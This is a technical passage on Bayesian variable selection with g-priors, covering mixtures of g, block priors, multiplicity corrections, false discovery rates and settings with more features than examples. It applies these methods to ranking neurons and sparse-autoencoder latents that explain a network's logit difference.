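The results for J differ by a factor of nearly 3,000 across the fixed values of g, but only 1.6 across the five mixtures. The mixtures differ more for K. Under hyper-g with a = 3, a single feature that explains nothing still gets a Bayes factor of 1/2, however many examples there are. This is why, as Liang and colleagues found, the posterior probability of the empty set does not approach 1 under hyper-g when the empty set is true. The same is true of empirical Bayes. The probability does approach 1 under the Zellner–Siow and hyper-g/n priors, because they shift towards larger g as n grows.

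The mixtures predict about equally well. In simulations with 100 examples and 15 uncorrelated features, Liang and colleagues found almost identical errors for Zellner–Siow, hyper-g and both empirical Bayes methods whenever at least one feature mattered. For ranking thousands of features, most of them presumably useless, how each prior treats K is a better basis for choosing, and it favors Zellner–Siow, hyper-g/n or the robust prior over hyper-g.

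Some statisticians would put more weight on large values of g. Mukhopadhyay observes that most mixtures peak near zero, while the popular fixed choices are large, and proposes a version of Zellner–Siow with n² in place of n. This version gives J about 500. Ley and Steel (2012), in *Mixtures of g-priors for Bayesian Model Averaging with Economic Applications*, centre their mixture on the benchmark rule, which sets g to the larger of n and p². They do this by matching the average of g/(1+g) to its value under that rule. In one of their economic datasets, with 72 countries and 41 candidate variables, p² is 1,681. For an SAE, the same method would centre the prior near a billion and bring back most of the penalty that made J's evidence vanish, so a mixture protects against a badly chosen g only if its own centre is sensible.

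### One very strong feature

All the mixtures above share a weakness when features differ greatly in strength. Som, Hans and MacEachern (2014), in *Block Hyper-g Priors in Bayesian Regression*, compared a set of strong features with a larger set that adds some weaker ones. They let the strong coefficients grow without limit and held everything else fixed, including the weaker coefficients and the errors. Under hyper-g, the Bayes factor for adding the weaker features went to zero, even though those features were real and the evidence for them had not changed. They call this the conditional Lindley paradox (Lindley's paradox is another name for Bartlett's). They prove that it also affects the robust prior and, when the strong features are uncorrelated with the weak ones, Maruyama and George's prior.

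This happens because the features share one g. Suppose that one feature, D, explains 99.9% of the variation in y over 100 prompts. Its F statistic is about 98,000, so the g that best fits the data is of that order. The penalty for adding a weaker feature, W, is √(1+g), which is then about 310, compared with about 5 if g were chosen for W alone.

A fixed g produces a similar result for a different reason. With g = 100, the prior shrinks D's coefficient by about 1%, which adds nearly 1% of the total variation to the error term A in the derivation of the Bayes factor. This is ten times the variation that D leaves unexplained, so W's contribution is negligible by comparison. In the limit, W's Bayes factor is 1/√(1+g), however well W fits.

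Suppose W is uncorrelated with D and always explains a fifth of what D leaves over, so that its coefficient stays 4.9 standard errors from zero. The Bayes factors for adding W to D are then:

| Share of y that D explains | g = 100 | Hyper-g | Block hyper-g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2,050 | 1,850 | 2,100 |
| 99% | 18 | 580 | 2,100 |
| 99.9% | 0.25 | 180 | 2,100 |
| 99.99% | 0.11 | 58 | 2,100 |

With a fixed g, the evidence turns against W once D explains somewhere between 99% and 99.9% of the variation. Under hyper-g, the evidence falls only as the square root of the variation D leaves unexplained, and it would not turn against W until D explained all but a few hundred-millionths of the variation. The theorem about mixtures is correct, but for a feature as clear as W, the practical danger comes mostly from fixing g. Weaker features start with less evidence, so a Bayes factor that would be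 20 beside a modest D could easily drop below 1.

### Separate values of g

The last column of the table uses Som and colleagues' remedy. They divide the features into blocks, give each block its own g with an independent hyper-g prior, and treat the blocks' coefficients as independent. D's strength then inflates only the g of its own block. Som and colleagues prove that the Bayes factor for the weaker block stays above a positive limit if features in different blocks are uncorrelated.

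The researcher must choose the blocks, which is difficult because the paradox returns inside any block that mixes very strong features with weak ones. Giving each layer of a network its own block would therefore not help a weak neuron that shares a layer with D.

In *Dirichlet process mixtures of block g priors for model selection and prediction* (2026, a revision of a 2024 preprint), Porwal and Rodriguez let the data choose the blocks. Features in a set share the same g if they are in the same block. A Dirichlet process assigns a probability to each way of grouping the features. If features are added one at a time, each joins an existing block with probability proportional to the block's size, or starts a new one with probability proportional to a number α. When α is close to zero, all features share one g, and when it is very large, each has its own. Porwal and Rodriguez put a prior on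 α as well.

The proof that the method avoids the conditional Lindley paradox requires uncorrelated features, though the Bayes factors also seemed to level off in a simulation with a correlation of 0.5. The method has no closed form for the Bayes factor, so it relies on random sampling.

To test it, they simulated 500 examples with 250, 500 or 750 candidate features. In each dataset, 100 features had large coefficients (drawn with standard deviation 10), 100 had small ones (standard deviation 1) and the rest had none. They selected every feature with a posterior inclusion probability above 0.5. Each cell below gives the percentage of small coefficients found, followed by the percentage of useless features selected by mistake, for versions based on hyper-g/n:

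| Candidates and their correlation | One shared g | A separate g for each feature | Dirichlet process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250, correlation 0.9 | 51 / 0.4 | 69 / 4.6 | 76 / 12.6 |
| 750, correlation 0 | 61 / 0.0 | 85 / 0.3 | 85 / 0.3 |
| 750, correlation 0.9 | 21 / 0.0 | 51 / 0.5 | 54 / 1.0 |

Separate values of g help to find weak features. Most of the gain comes from giving up the shared g, and the grouping adds little. Porwal and Rodriguez describe the increase in false positives as very small, which is fair for 750 candidates but not for 250 highly correlated ones, where the method selected one useless feature in eight. Fixed blocks can do much worse. When the researchers put all the useless features in a separate block, the model estimated a tiny g for that block and, with 250 or 500 candidates, selected every useless feature.

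The methods differed little in predictive accuracy on real data, which recorded daily ozone levels near Los Angeles and had 44 candidate predictors. None of these tests had more than 1.5 candidates per example, while an SAE can easily produce more than a hundred per example.

### When one direction dominates a layer

Weak features are at risk of being missed when a direction that dominates a layer's activations also accounts for nearly all of the variation in y. This could happen if half the prompts came from a template that raises the logit difference by a large, constant amount. The direction would rank first, and the features that explain the differences within each template could fall below the threshold. If y barely depends on the direction, the weak features are not at risk, even if the activations vary a thousand times more along it than along any other, because under the g-prior,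 the results don't depend on the features' units.

If the researcher can identify the direction beforehand, a simpler solution than block priors is to include it in every feature set, even the empty one, just as every set includes the intercept. Bayarri and colleagues set up the problem in this general form, with a flat prior on the coefficients that all models share. The Bayes factor formula stays the same except that n − 1 becomes n − 2 and R² becomes the share of the *remaining* variation that the set explains. With g = 100, W's score is then about 4,900 whether D accounts for 90% of y or 99.99%. The researcher loses only the score for D, whose importance was already clear.

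## How much evidence does one feature need against thousands of rivals?

Neuron J accounts for 20% of the variation in a logit difference over 100 prompts, which gives it a Bayes factor of about 5,500 with g = 100. This Bayes factor is the same whether the researcher recorded only J or all 32,768 neurons, but a high one is much more likely to turn up by chance among 32,768. If all of them were independent normal noise, about 1,050 would still have a Bayes factor above 1, and there would be a 10% chance that at least one matched J's R².

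*Bayes and empirical-Bayes multiplicity adjustment in the variable-selection problem* (Scott and Berger, 2010) points out that a Bayes factor penalizes the number of features in a set but not the number of candidates. A correction for the number of comparisons has to come from the prior over feature sets.

### Fixed inclusion probabilities

The simplest prior gives all 2^p feature sets the same probability, as in the example with four sets. This is equivalent to including each feature independently with probability 1/2. With 32,768 candidates, the expected set size is 16,384, with a standard deviation of about 91, so a researcher who adopts this prior is practically certain, before seeing any data, that the output depends on more than 16,000 features. Under this prior, each of the 1,050 lucky noise features, tested on its own, would have better than even odds of belonging in the equation.

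A second option is a smaller inclusion probability w, which gives a set of q features the prior probability w^q (1−w)^(p−q). If the researcher expects about five features to matter, w is 5/32,768 and J's posterior odds relative to the empty set are 0.84. Ley and Steel write that no fixed inclusion probability can correct for multiplicity. Scott and Berger limit that claim to fixed values that don't depend on p. Choosing w by hand also makes the result depend on a guess. If 200 features matter and the researcher expected five, the penalty on each is about 40 times too heavy.

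Scott and Berger prove that estimating w from the outputs, by choosing the value that maximizes the average marginal likelihood over all sets, can go badly wrong. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so if the empty set has the highest marginal likelihood, the maximum is at w = 0, which puts all the weight on the empty set. That set then gets a posterior probability of 1, even if its marginal likelihood is only slightly higher than the next set's.

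### Equal probability for every size

Scott and Berger instead treat w as unknown, with a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and average over it:

$$\int_0^1 w^q(1-w)^{p-q}\,dw = \frac{1}{(p+1)\binom{p}{q}}$$

The binomial coefficient is the number of sets with q features, so each of the p + 1 possible sizes gets the same total probability, divided equally among the sets of that size. The statistician Harold Jeffreys had already suggested this division in 1939.

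There is one empty set and there are 32,768 sets with a single feature, so {J} starts with prior odds of 1/32,768 against the empty set. Its posterior odds are

$$5{,}500 \times \frac{1}{32{,}768} \approx 0.17$$

or about six to one against J. This looks like a crushing penalty, but J is not far from overcoming it, because Bayes factors rise steeply with fit and sample size. An R² of 0.23 would give even odds, and 0.27 would give 19 to 1 in favor. With R² still at 0.20 and g equal to the number of prompts, 117 prompts would be enough for even odds and about 145 for 19 to 1.

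The penalty for adding a feature shrinks as the set grows. The prior odds of adding one more feature to a set of q are (q+1)/(p−q), which is about 1/16,384 for the second feature and 1/3,276 for the tenth. The odds rise because w is probably higher if nine features already belong in the equation.

Scott and Berger tried this prior on simulated data with ten real features and a growing number of noise features. The table counts the features whose posterior inclusion probability was above 1/2:

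| Noise features | Equal prior for all sets: real / false | Size-uniform prior: real / false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 / 0 | 9 / 0 |
| 10 | 7 / 2 | 7 / 1 |
| 40 | 7 / 5 | 6 / 0 |
| 90 | 7 / 10 | 4 / 0 |

Without the correction, most of the features selected in the last row were noise. With the correction, the method selected no noise features but missed six of the ten real ones. One of the missed features, with a coefficient of 0.41, had an inclusion probability of 0.96 when there was one noise feature and 0.22 when there were 90.

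The correction can also change the ranking. In Scott and Berger's analysis of ozone levels near Los Angeles, with 65 candidates, replacing the equal prior with the size-uniform one lowered one variable's inclusion probability from 0.83 to 0.42. It raised the probability for an interaction between two other variables from 0.71 to 0.86. This increase is an exception to Scott and Berger's description of all the variables as less impressive after the correction.

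When features outnumber examples, the size-uniform prior puts most of its probability on sets that are too large for the data. Its expected set size is 16,384, the same as the equal prior's, although it spreads its probability far more widely across sizes. Berger, García-Donato and colleagues (2016), in *Bayesian variable selection in high dimensional problems*, calculate the share of the prior that falls on sets with at least n − 1 features, which fit any output perfectly. For 100 prompts and 32,768 candidates, that share is 99.7%. A researcher can rule out the largest sets in advance by giving zero probability to any set with n or more features, as *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes. This limit doesn't change the odds between any two permitted sets, so J's 0.17 stays the same, but it does change the inclusion probabilities.

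### Paying for the search twice

Setting g to p² divides the odds by about p for each feature. Ley and Steel point out that this penalty multiplies with the one from the prior over feature sets. Either the size-uniform prior or a fixed inclusion probability of 1/p therefore divides the odds by p again for the first feature. J's Bayes factor with g = p² was 1.9, and the second penalty turns that into odds of about 17,000 to one against.

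The next table shows how many standard errors from zero a first feature's coefficient must be for the feature to reach even odds, if the noise variance is known. J's coefficient is 4.9 standard errors from zero. The last row uses a "complexity prior", which makes each additional feature a further factor of p less likely.

| Prior over feature sets | g = n = 100 | g = p² |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all sets | 2.2 | 4.6 |
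| Size-uniform | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Complexity prior | 6.8 | 7.9 |

Rossell (2018), in *Concentration of posterior probabilities and normalized L0 criteria in regression*, warns against choosing the strictest combination of priors just because it has the best large-sample guarantees. Wide coefficient priors and sparse priors over variable sets both penalize larger sets regardless of the data. In his simulations, they missed many real variables, even though only 5, 10 or 20 were real. The complexity prior has better large-sample guarantees than the size-uniform prior, but it did worse at balancing missed variables against false ones. For network features, it makes more sense to keep g near n, or use a mixture centred there, and let the prior over feature sets account for the number of features searched.

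### The expected share of false discoveries

A researcher who plans to study the top-ranked features will want to know how many are likely to be false discoveries, meaning selected features whose true coefficient is zero. The probability that a selected feature is false is 1 minus its posterior inclusion probability. Wen (2018), in *A Unified View of False Discovery Rate Control*, defines the Bayesian false discovery rate as the average of these probabilities over the selected features. Here is a made-up example with five features:

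| Feature | Inclusion probability | Probability of being false | Expected false share if the list ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 4.7% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 8.5% |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 14.8% |

To keep the expected share below 5%, the researcher stops after the third feature, and for 10%, after the fourth. Selecting everything above 1/2 would include all five, of which 0.74 would be false on average. The rate describes the whole list, so the fourth feature still has a 20% chance of being false even though the expected share for the first four is 8.5%. In a model where features are random draws from a common population, *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) shows that choosing features by their probability of being false gives the most selections for a given false discovery rate. (Knockoffs, a non-Bayesian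 method, aim for a similar target without a prior.)

The averaging is valid even when features are correlated, because expected values always add, but the right probabilities are hard to get. Wen proves that with many tests, the Bayesian rate matches the long-run rate over repeated datasets if the model has the right proportion of useless features and the right score distributions for useful and useless features. *On spike and slab empirical Bayes multiple testing* (2018) proves that a related rule also reaches its target for a class of sparse signals.

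Underestimating the proportion of useless features inflates false discoveries. Suppose one feature in a thousand matters, but the researcher gives each a prior probability of 1/2. A feature with a Bayes factor of 99 then gets an inclusion probability of 0.99. With the correct prior of 1/1000, its inclusion probability would be 0.09.

Errors elsewhere in the model matter too. In simulations, *The Influence of Misspecified Covariance on False Discovery Control* (2017) finds that the rate stays at its target only if the model has both the strength and the structure of the dependence in the data right. Hadj-Amar and Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian Variable Selection with the Quasi-Posterior*, set a 5% target and simulated data that broke the model's assumptions in several ways:

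- For counts that varied far more than a Poisson model allows, the Poisson analysis never got its false discovery rate below 20%.
- When every feature was zero on half the examples and the output had no noise there, the standard normal model stayed above 5% even with 750 examples.
- When the errors had heavy tails, the normal model met the target but missed more real features than their alternative method in small samples.

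None of these simulations had more than 50 candidate features. The second is the most worrying for SAE latents, since a researcher's candidates might all be inactive on many prompts, and the output might barely vary there. A 5% target on network features is therefore a rough guide until someone checks it on networks where the right answer is known.

### Screening the candidates first

Searching through sets drawn from 32,768 features is slow, so a researcher might first keep only the 300 that correlate most strongly with y. If they then compute the Bayes factors from the same 100 prompts and set p = 300 in the prior, J's posterior odds rise from 0.17 to 18, even though the evidence for J has not changed. The researcher has used the outputs twice, first to choose the candidates and then to score them, and the prior no longer accounts for the 32,468 discarded features.

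If all 32,768 features were noise, the best 300 would nearly all have an R² above 0.067 and a Bayes factor above 3. On average, one feature would reach an R² of 0.16, which gives a Bayes factor of about 600. The odds would be two to one in favor of this useless feature with p = 300, but about 50 to one against it with p = 32,768.

The simplest remedy is to keep p = 32,768 in the prior and use screening only to save computing time. The odds between the surviving sets are then correct, and the only sets lost are those that contain a discarded feature. Some of those may be worth having, since the screen would probably discard the neuron with an R² of 0.04 that was worth adding only alongside J.

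Screening features without using y needs no such correction. A researcher who drops latents that never fire, or decides in advance to study one layer, can use the number of features that remain as p.

The other remedy is data splitting: screen on 50 prompts and score the survivors on the other 50. The prior can then use the number of survivors, but J's Bayes factor drops from 5,500 to 29 if its R² is still 0.20 and g is 50. The table assumes that 0.20 is also J's long-run R², and that the rival features are noise:

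| Method | Chance that J survives screening | J's posterior odds if it does |
|---|---|---|
| No split, p = 32,768 | no screening | 0.17 |
| Split, keep 300 | about 76% | 0.10 |
| Split, keep 10 | about 36% | 2.9 |

Keeping 300 features is worse than not splitting at all. Keeping ten gives J good odds if it survives, but it probably won't. Splitting is more attractive when new prompts are easy to get, because a researcher could screen on the original 100 prompts and score the 300 survivors on 100 new ones. If J's R² were 0.20 again, odds of 18 to 1 would be legitimate, although features that pass a screen tend to do somewhat worse on new data because luck helped them pass.

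## What happens to the g-prior when features outnumber examples?

A g-prior can score a small set such as {J} no matter how many other neurons the researcher recorded. But with 100 prompts, the g-prior is undefined for any set of 100 or more neurons, and fewer than one in 10^9,500 of the possible sets drawn from 32,768 neurons has fewer than 100. To compute inclusion probabilities, a researcher must either exclude the large sets or score them another way.

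### Why the prior breaks down

The g-prior's covariance contains the inverse of X'X. Every centred column sums to zero over the n examples, so its last entry follows from the other n − 1, and at most n − 1 columns can be linearly independent. X'X has a row and a column for each of the q features, but its rank cannot exceed n − 1. If q is larger than that, X'X has no inverse. Here is a case with three examples and three features:

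$$X = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&2\\-1&1&0\\0&-2&-2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad X'X=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&2\\0&6&6\\2&6&8\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \det(X'X)=0$$

If the third feature equals the sum of the first two on every example, raising the first two coefficients by 1 and lowering the third by 1 changes none of the predictions. The g-prior is wide in directions where the predictions change little, so it would have to be infinitely wide in this one. That would make the prior improper and the Bayes factor arbitrary.

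With n examples, a set of more than n − 1 features is singular. A set of exactly n − 1 features, which Berger and colleagues call saturated, still has a g-prior but fits any output perfectly. Smaller sets keep their ordinary Bayes factors as long as their columns are linearly independent.

That condition can also fail for small sets of features, as Baragatti and Pommeret (2012) point out in *A Study of Variable Selection Using g-Prior Distribution with Ridge Parameter*. If two SAE latents fire only on the same single prompt, their columns are proportional, so the Gram matrix for just those two has no inverse.

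### Forbidding large sets

The simplest fix is the limit on set size described earlier, which gives singular sets a prior probability of zero. Steel and Zens (2024) use it in *Model Uncertainty in Latent Gaussian Models with Univariate Link Function*, which extends the g-prior to counts and other non-normal outputs. They prove that under the usual priors a singular set has no valid posterior distribution. The rule doesn't limit the number of candidates, since the search algorithm rejects any set that breaks it.

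Steel and Zens justify the rule by saying such large models would rarely matter in practice. That is harder to accept for networks, where an output may depend on thousands of neurons. A better justification is that 100 prompts cannot determine the coefficients of 100 neurons, whether or not the network uses them all. Under the rule, the inclusion probabilities describe the best explanations with at most 99 neurons, and the effects of the others go into the error term.

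The effect of forbidding singular feature sets depends on the prior over sets. Under the size-uniform prior, it removes nearly all of the prior probability. Steel and Zens let the researcher choose an expected set size, and chose five in their simulations. With 32,768 candidate features and 100 prompts, that prior puts only about one part in 70 million of its probability on sets of 99 or more features, so forbidding the singular ones changes almost nothing.

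One of the two methods in *BLOG* (2025) avoids large sets by scoring one variable at a time with a g-prior. Popa, Basu and colleagues applied it to up to 915 urinary metabolites in 15 people with tuberculosis. They measured each metabolite at four time points, so each fit has six coefficients and 45 observed changes. The number of metabolites cannot make a set singular, but this method also cannot find a metabolite that matters only alongside another. Their second method models all the variables jointly, but with a different prior.

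### Adding a ridge term

Gupta and Ibrahim proposed a different repair in 2007. They add a positive number λ to every diagonal entry of the matrix before inverting it. If λ is measured relative to the noise variance, the prior becomes

$$\beta \mid \sigma^2 \sim N\Big(0,\; \sigma^2\big(\tfrac{1}{g}X'X + \lambda I\big)^{-1}\Big)$$

This inverse always exists. In a direction that the examples leave undetermined, the prior variance is σ²/λ instead of infinity.

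Baragatti and Pommeret suggest λ = 1/p, so that the ridge term matters less when there are many candidates. They also raise g slightly to keep the trace of the inverse covariance (the sum of its diagonal entries) the same as without the ridge. In their simulation with 300 variables, g rose from 50 to 50.009. If p is so large that 1/p causes numerical problems, they suggest setting a minimum value for λ. Posch, Arbeiter and Pilz (2019), in *A novel Bayesian approach for variable selection in linear regression models*, use 1/300 as the minimum and replace p with the number of features in the set.

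A tiny λ makes the prior extremely wide in the undetermined directions, but this doesn't cause Bartlett's paradox. The penalty for a coefficient depends on how much the data narrow its distribution. In an undetermined direction the posterior is exactly as wide as the prior, so there is no penalty.

The size of λ matters more in directions that the data determine weakly, and how much it matters there depends on the features' units. Suppose λ is 1/32,768 and g is 100. If J's activations have a standard deviation of 1, its Bayes factor is still 5,500. If the standard deviation is 0.001, the ridge term dominates the prior and the Bayes factor drops to about 1,700. Standardizing the columns prevents this. Posch and colleagues standardize theirs, but they don't scale λ by the noise variance, so the output's units also matter in their version.

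Baragatti and Pommeret conclude from a sensitivity analysis that g and λ have little influence on the results. They simulated yes-or-no outputs and counted how many of 12 relevant variables each run selected. Most runs with their usual prior on set size selected eight, including runs with g = 100 and λ anywhere from 1/300 to 10. But of two runs with λ = 1/300, the one with g = 1,003.6 selected eight and the one with g = 1,000 selected none. The random search probably caused this difference, so it is hard to tell how much the prior matters.

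The simulation also provides little evidence about singular sets, because it had 100 training examples and the search typically visited sets of no more than 15 variables in the main runs. The matrices lacked an inverse only when the search picked variables that the researchers had built as exact combinations of others.

### Using the singular values

Maruyama and George start from the singular value decomposition, which splits X into r = min(q, n − 1) principal components:

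$$X = \sum_{i=1}^{r} d_i\, u_i w_i'$$

Here u_i is a pattern across the examples, w_i is a direction among the coefficients, and the singular value d_i measures how strongly the features vary together along that component. Zellner's prior gives the coefficient along w_i a variance of gσ²/d_i², which is largest for the weakest component. Maruyama and George replace it with

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1+g}{d_r^2} - \frac{1}{d_i^2}\right)$$

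where d_r is the smallest singular value. Unless g is small, this is nearly the same for every component. In a singular set, the remaining directions get any proper prior, which integrates to 1 and drops out.

With their beta-prime prior on g, the Bayes factor has a closed form for sets of any size:

$$\mathrm{BF} = \begin{cases} \left(\dfrac{\bar d}{d_q}\right)^{-q} \dfrac{B\big(\frac q2+\frac14,\,\frac{n-q}{2}-\frac34\big)}{B\big(\frac14,\,\frac{n-q}{2}-\frac34\big)}\; \dfrac{\big(1-R^2+d_q^2\lVert\hat\beta\rVert^2\big)^{-\frac q2-\frac14}}{(1-R^2)^{\frac{n-q}{2}-\frac34}} & q<n-1\\[3ex] \big(\bar d\,\lVert\hat\beta_{\min}\rVert\big)^{-(n-1)} & q\ge n-1 \end{cases}$$

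B is the beta function, d̄ is the geometric mean of the singular values, and β̂ is the least-squares estimate after the centred outputs have been scaled to length 1. When q is at least n − 1, many coefficient vectors can fit those outputs perfectly, and β̂_min is the shortest of them. (The formula also requires standardized columns.)

The second line shows why large components help. If c_i is the correlation between the output and pattern u_i, then

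$$\lVert\hat\beta_{\min}\rVert^2 = \sum_i \frac{c_i^2}{d_i^2}$$

An output that follows a large component needs only small coefficients, because the features vary a lot in that direction. A prior with similar variance along every component assigns higher density to small coefficients, which raises the Bayes factor. Maruyama and George consider this desirable because the data determine the coefficients of large components most precisely.

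Suppose three standardized features, measured on three prompts, have squared singular values of 8 and 1. The feature matrix is singular, and the three features together fit any output perfectly. Their Bayes factor is 2.8 if the output follows the larger component, 0.35 if it follows the smaller one, and 0.63 if it follows both equally.

Because of the exponent n − 1, these differences grow quickly with sample size. With 100 prompts, if two singular sets have the same d̄ but one fits with coefficients 10% shorter overall, that set's Bayes factor is about 34,000 times the other's. Coefficient length matters much less in small sets of features. If two neurons with a correlation of 0.9 jointly explain 20% of the variation on 100 prompts, they score about 73 when the output follows their sum and 56 when it follows their difference. With the same prior on g but Zellner's covariance, the score is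 244 in both cases.

Maruyama and George tested their formula on a very hard problem, with 12 examples and 16 candidate features, 14 of which were real. In 500 simulated datasets, the true set never ranked first, and the top-ranked set always had fewer than 12 features. But among the 120 possible sets of 14 features, all of which fit perfectly, the true set ranked first in 13–14% of the datasets, compared with 0.8% by chance. The setup suited their prior, because all the real features had the same coefficient. They acknowledge that the results of such simulations depend mainly on the assumed prior.

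### A Bayes factor of exactly 1

In their 2016 draft, Berger and colleagues change the g-prior as little as possible by replacing X'X with X'X + T, where T fills in only the directions the examples leave undetermined. This is like adding q − n + 1 imaginary examples. The inverse of X'X + T is a generalized inverse of X'X, meaning a matrix G for which X'X G X'X = X'X. Many choices of T are possible, but they all give every singular set a Bayes factor of exactly 1, whatever the outputs are.

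To see why, split the coefficients into n − 1 combinations that affect the predictions and a remainder that doesn't. The prior for the remainder is proper and the outputs cannot change it, so it integrates to 1. What is left is equivalent to a saturated set, which fits perfectly. Putting q = n − 1 and R² = 1 into the ordinary formula gives

$$\mathrm{BF} = \frac{(1+g)^{(n-1-(n-1))/2}}{[1+g(1-1)]^{(n-1)/2}} = 1$$

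This holds for every g, so it also holds for every mixture of g-priors. (The draft leaves the last step of its proof unfinished, a product of determinants, but the product does equal 1.)

Using the actual number of features in the formula would be a mistake. With 109 features, 100 prompts and g = 100, the formula would give 101⁻⁵, or about one in ten billion. This penalizes the set for ten coefficients whose distributions are not narrowed by the data.

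The centred outputs have variance σ² in every direction under the empty set, and (1+g)σ² in every direction under a singular set with Zellner's scaling. Since σ² is unknown and its prior has no preferred scale, these two predictions are the same, and no output can be evidence for one set over the other. Under Maruyama and George's prior, the predicted variance is proportional to d_i², so an output that varies mostly along the components with large d_i is evidence for the singular set.

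The ridge version's Bayes factor for a singular set also approaches 1 as λ goes to zero. Some statisticians instead use the Moore–Penrose inverse, a generalized inverse that gives the undetermined directions zero variance. This also produces a Bayes factor of 1, but Baragatti and Pommeret object that the resulting posterior rules out the usual sampling algorithms.

Berger and colleagues assume that a large set always has n − 1 independent columns, but sparse latents can violate this. If 200 latents fire only on the same three prompts, their columns span at most three dimensions and usually cannot fit the output perfectly. The argument about predictions still works, but q in the formula becomes the number of dimensions the columns span, so the 200 latents are penalized like a set of at most three.

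### Can the data tell two singular sets apart?

Maruyama and George agree that Zellner's original prior cannot distinguish between sets that fit perfectly. They present their formula's ability to do so as an advantage, and knew of no other closed-form criterion that could. Berger and colleagues think that no criterion should distinguish between such sets. Bayarri and colleagues took from Jeffreys the principle that a minimal sample should not favor either model, and Berger and colleagues extend it to singular sets, which have even less data per coefficient.

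Another question in the draft is whether Maruyama and George's prior depends on the features' units. Bayarri and colleagues also list independence from units among their criteria. The formula on its own depends on them. For example, two uncorrelated features with equal variance on three prompts together get a Bayes factor of 1. If a researcher records the first feature in units that make its values ten times as large, the Bayes factor becomes 10 when the output follows the first feature and 0.1 when it follows the second.

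Maruyama and George prevent this by standardizing every column first. But the score still depends on how the researcher combines features. Suppose two neurons have a correlation of 0.9 on three prompts and the output follows their sum. The Bayes factor is 4.4, but it drops to 1 if the researcher replaces the neurons with their sum and difference and standardizes again, even though both pairs can make exactly the same predictions. Standardizing also gives a latent that fires weakly on one prompt as much total variation as a neuron active on all of them.

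So the data can separate two singular sets only if we assume something about the sizes of the coefficients. That assumption may be reasonable when thousands of neurons make contributions of similar size, but it is a poor one when the output barely depends on the directions in which activations vary most. For ranking features, a Bayes factor of 1 seems the safer default, since a factor of 34,000 that comes mostly from the prior could easily be mistaken for evidence.

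### A simulation with 8,408 genes

Berger and colleagues tried their method on gene-expression measurements from 41 brain tumours. They kept the real measurements of 8,408 genes but generated the output themselves:

$$y = 1.3x_1 + 0.3x_2 - 1.2x_3 - 0.5x_4 + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0,\,0.5)$$

They used the size-uniform prior over feature sets, the robust prior on g and no intercept. Because they already knew the Bayes factor of every singular set, they only had to search the smaller sets. In *BayesVarSel*, Garcia-Donato and Forte (2016) describe a package for Bayesian variable selection and list support for more features than examples as future work, so the draft relies on a modified version of the package.

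The researchers then repeated the analysis with only the first 30, 20 and 10 tumours. The first row below is the posterior probability of all singular and saturated sets together, and the other rows are inclusion probabilities:

| | 41 examples | 30 examples | 20 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular or saturated sets | 0.004 | 0.320 | 0.830 | 0.995 |
| x₁ | 0.843 | 0.300 | 0.417 | 0.497 |
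| x₂ | 0.154 | 0.171 | 0.416 | 0.497 |
| x₃ | 0.766 | 0.173 | 0.415 | 0.497 |
| x₄ | 0.002 | 0.160 | 0.415 | 0.497 |
| Useless genes, average | 0.002 | 0.159 | 0.414 | 0.497 |
| Useless genes, highest | 0.038 | 0.251 | 0.419 | 0.497 |

With 41 examples, the method identifies the two strongest genes, giving them far higher probabilities than any useless gene. It also gives x₂ a probability well above that of any useless gene but misses x₄ completely, even though x₄ has a larger coefficient than x₂. With 30 examples, x₁ still ranks first, but at least one useless gene ranks above x₃. With 20, the most probable set consists of two useless genes. With 10, the empty set and the set of all 8,408 genes tie as the most probable, because they have the same prior probability and both have a Bayes factor of 1.

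For comparison, the researchers ran the lasso on all 41 examples. The lasso is a form of least squares that penalizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero. They chose the size of the penalty by cross-validation, which tests predictions on held-out examples, and repeated this 100 times. With the penalty that gave the smallest prediction error, the lasso selected x₁, x₂ and x₃ along with 17 to 38 useless genes. With a stricter rule for choosing the penalty, it typically selected x₂ and two useless genes, and it did not select x₄ at any penalty.

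The Bayesian method did better at excluding useless genes, but the comparison used one simulated output with a strong signal. If the four genes had been uncorrelated and standardized, they would have explained about 87% of the variation, compared with 20% for J.

### Why every feature drifts toward 1/2

The values near 1/2 in the last two columns come from the prior. Write P_S for the posterior probability of the singular and saturated sets, and C for the average Bayes factor of the smaller sets, weighted by the prior. Under the size-uniform prior without an intercept, n of the p + 1 possible sizes are below n, so

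$$P_S = \frac{p-n+1}{(p-n+1) + nC}$$

With 8,408 genes and 41 examples, C must exceed 204 for the smaller sets to be more probable than not. With 10 examples, it must exceed 840. The reported probabilities imply that C was about 50,000 with 41 examples and 4 with 10.

The inclusion probability of feature j is a weighted average:

$$P(j) = (1-P_S)\,P(j \mid \text{smaller sets}) + P_S\,\frac{p+n}{2p}$$

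The last fraction is the average size of the singular and saturated sets divided by p. It is the same for every feature and close to 1/2 when p is much larger than n. As P_S approaches 1, every inclusion probability approaches this fraction, which is almost exactly the prior inclusion probability.

This explains why the probability of x₁ drops from 0.497 to 0.300 before rising to 0.843 as examples are added. The evidence first rules out the enormous sets, which lowers every probability, and only later singles out x₁. Berger and colleagues attribute the low values at 30 examples to the parsimony of the Bayesian approach. This overstates its parsimony, because the useless genes' average probability of 0.159 is about half of 0.320 and so comes almost entirely from the singular sets. Summed over all the useless genes, these probabilities give an expected total of about 1,300 useless genes in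 the equation.

J would become indistinguishable from the other neurons in the same way. With 100 prompts, 32,768 neurons and an intercept, C has to reach 330 for even odds. If all the other neurons were independent noise and g were 100, the expected value of C would be below 2. J and every other neuron would then have an inclusion probability of 0.50 to two decimal places.

However, singular sets with a Bayes factor of 1 add the same amount to every feature's probability, so excluding them doesn't change the features' ranking. The researcher can therefore compute the probabilities from the smaller sets alone and report P_S separately as a measure of how inconclusive the data are. This doesn't work with Maruyama and George's formula, which gives some singular sets far higher scores than others and so raises the probabilities of the features they contain.

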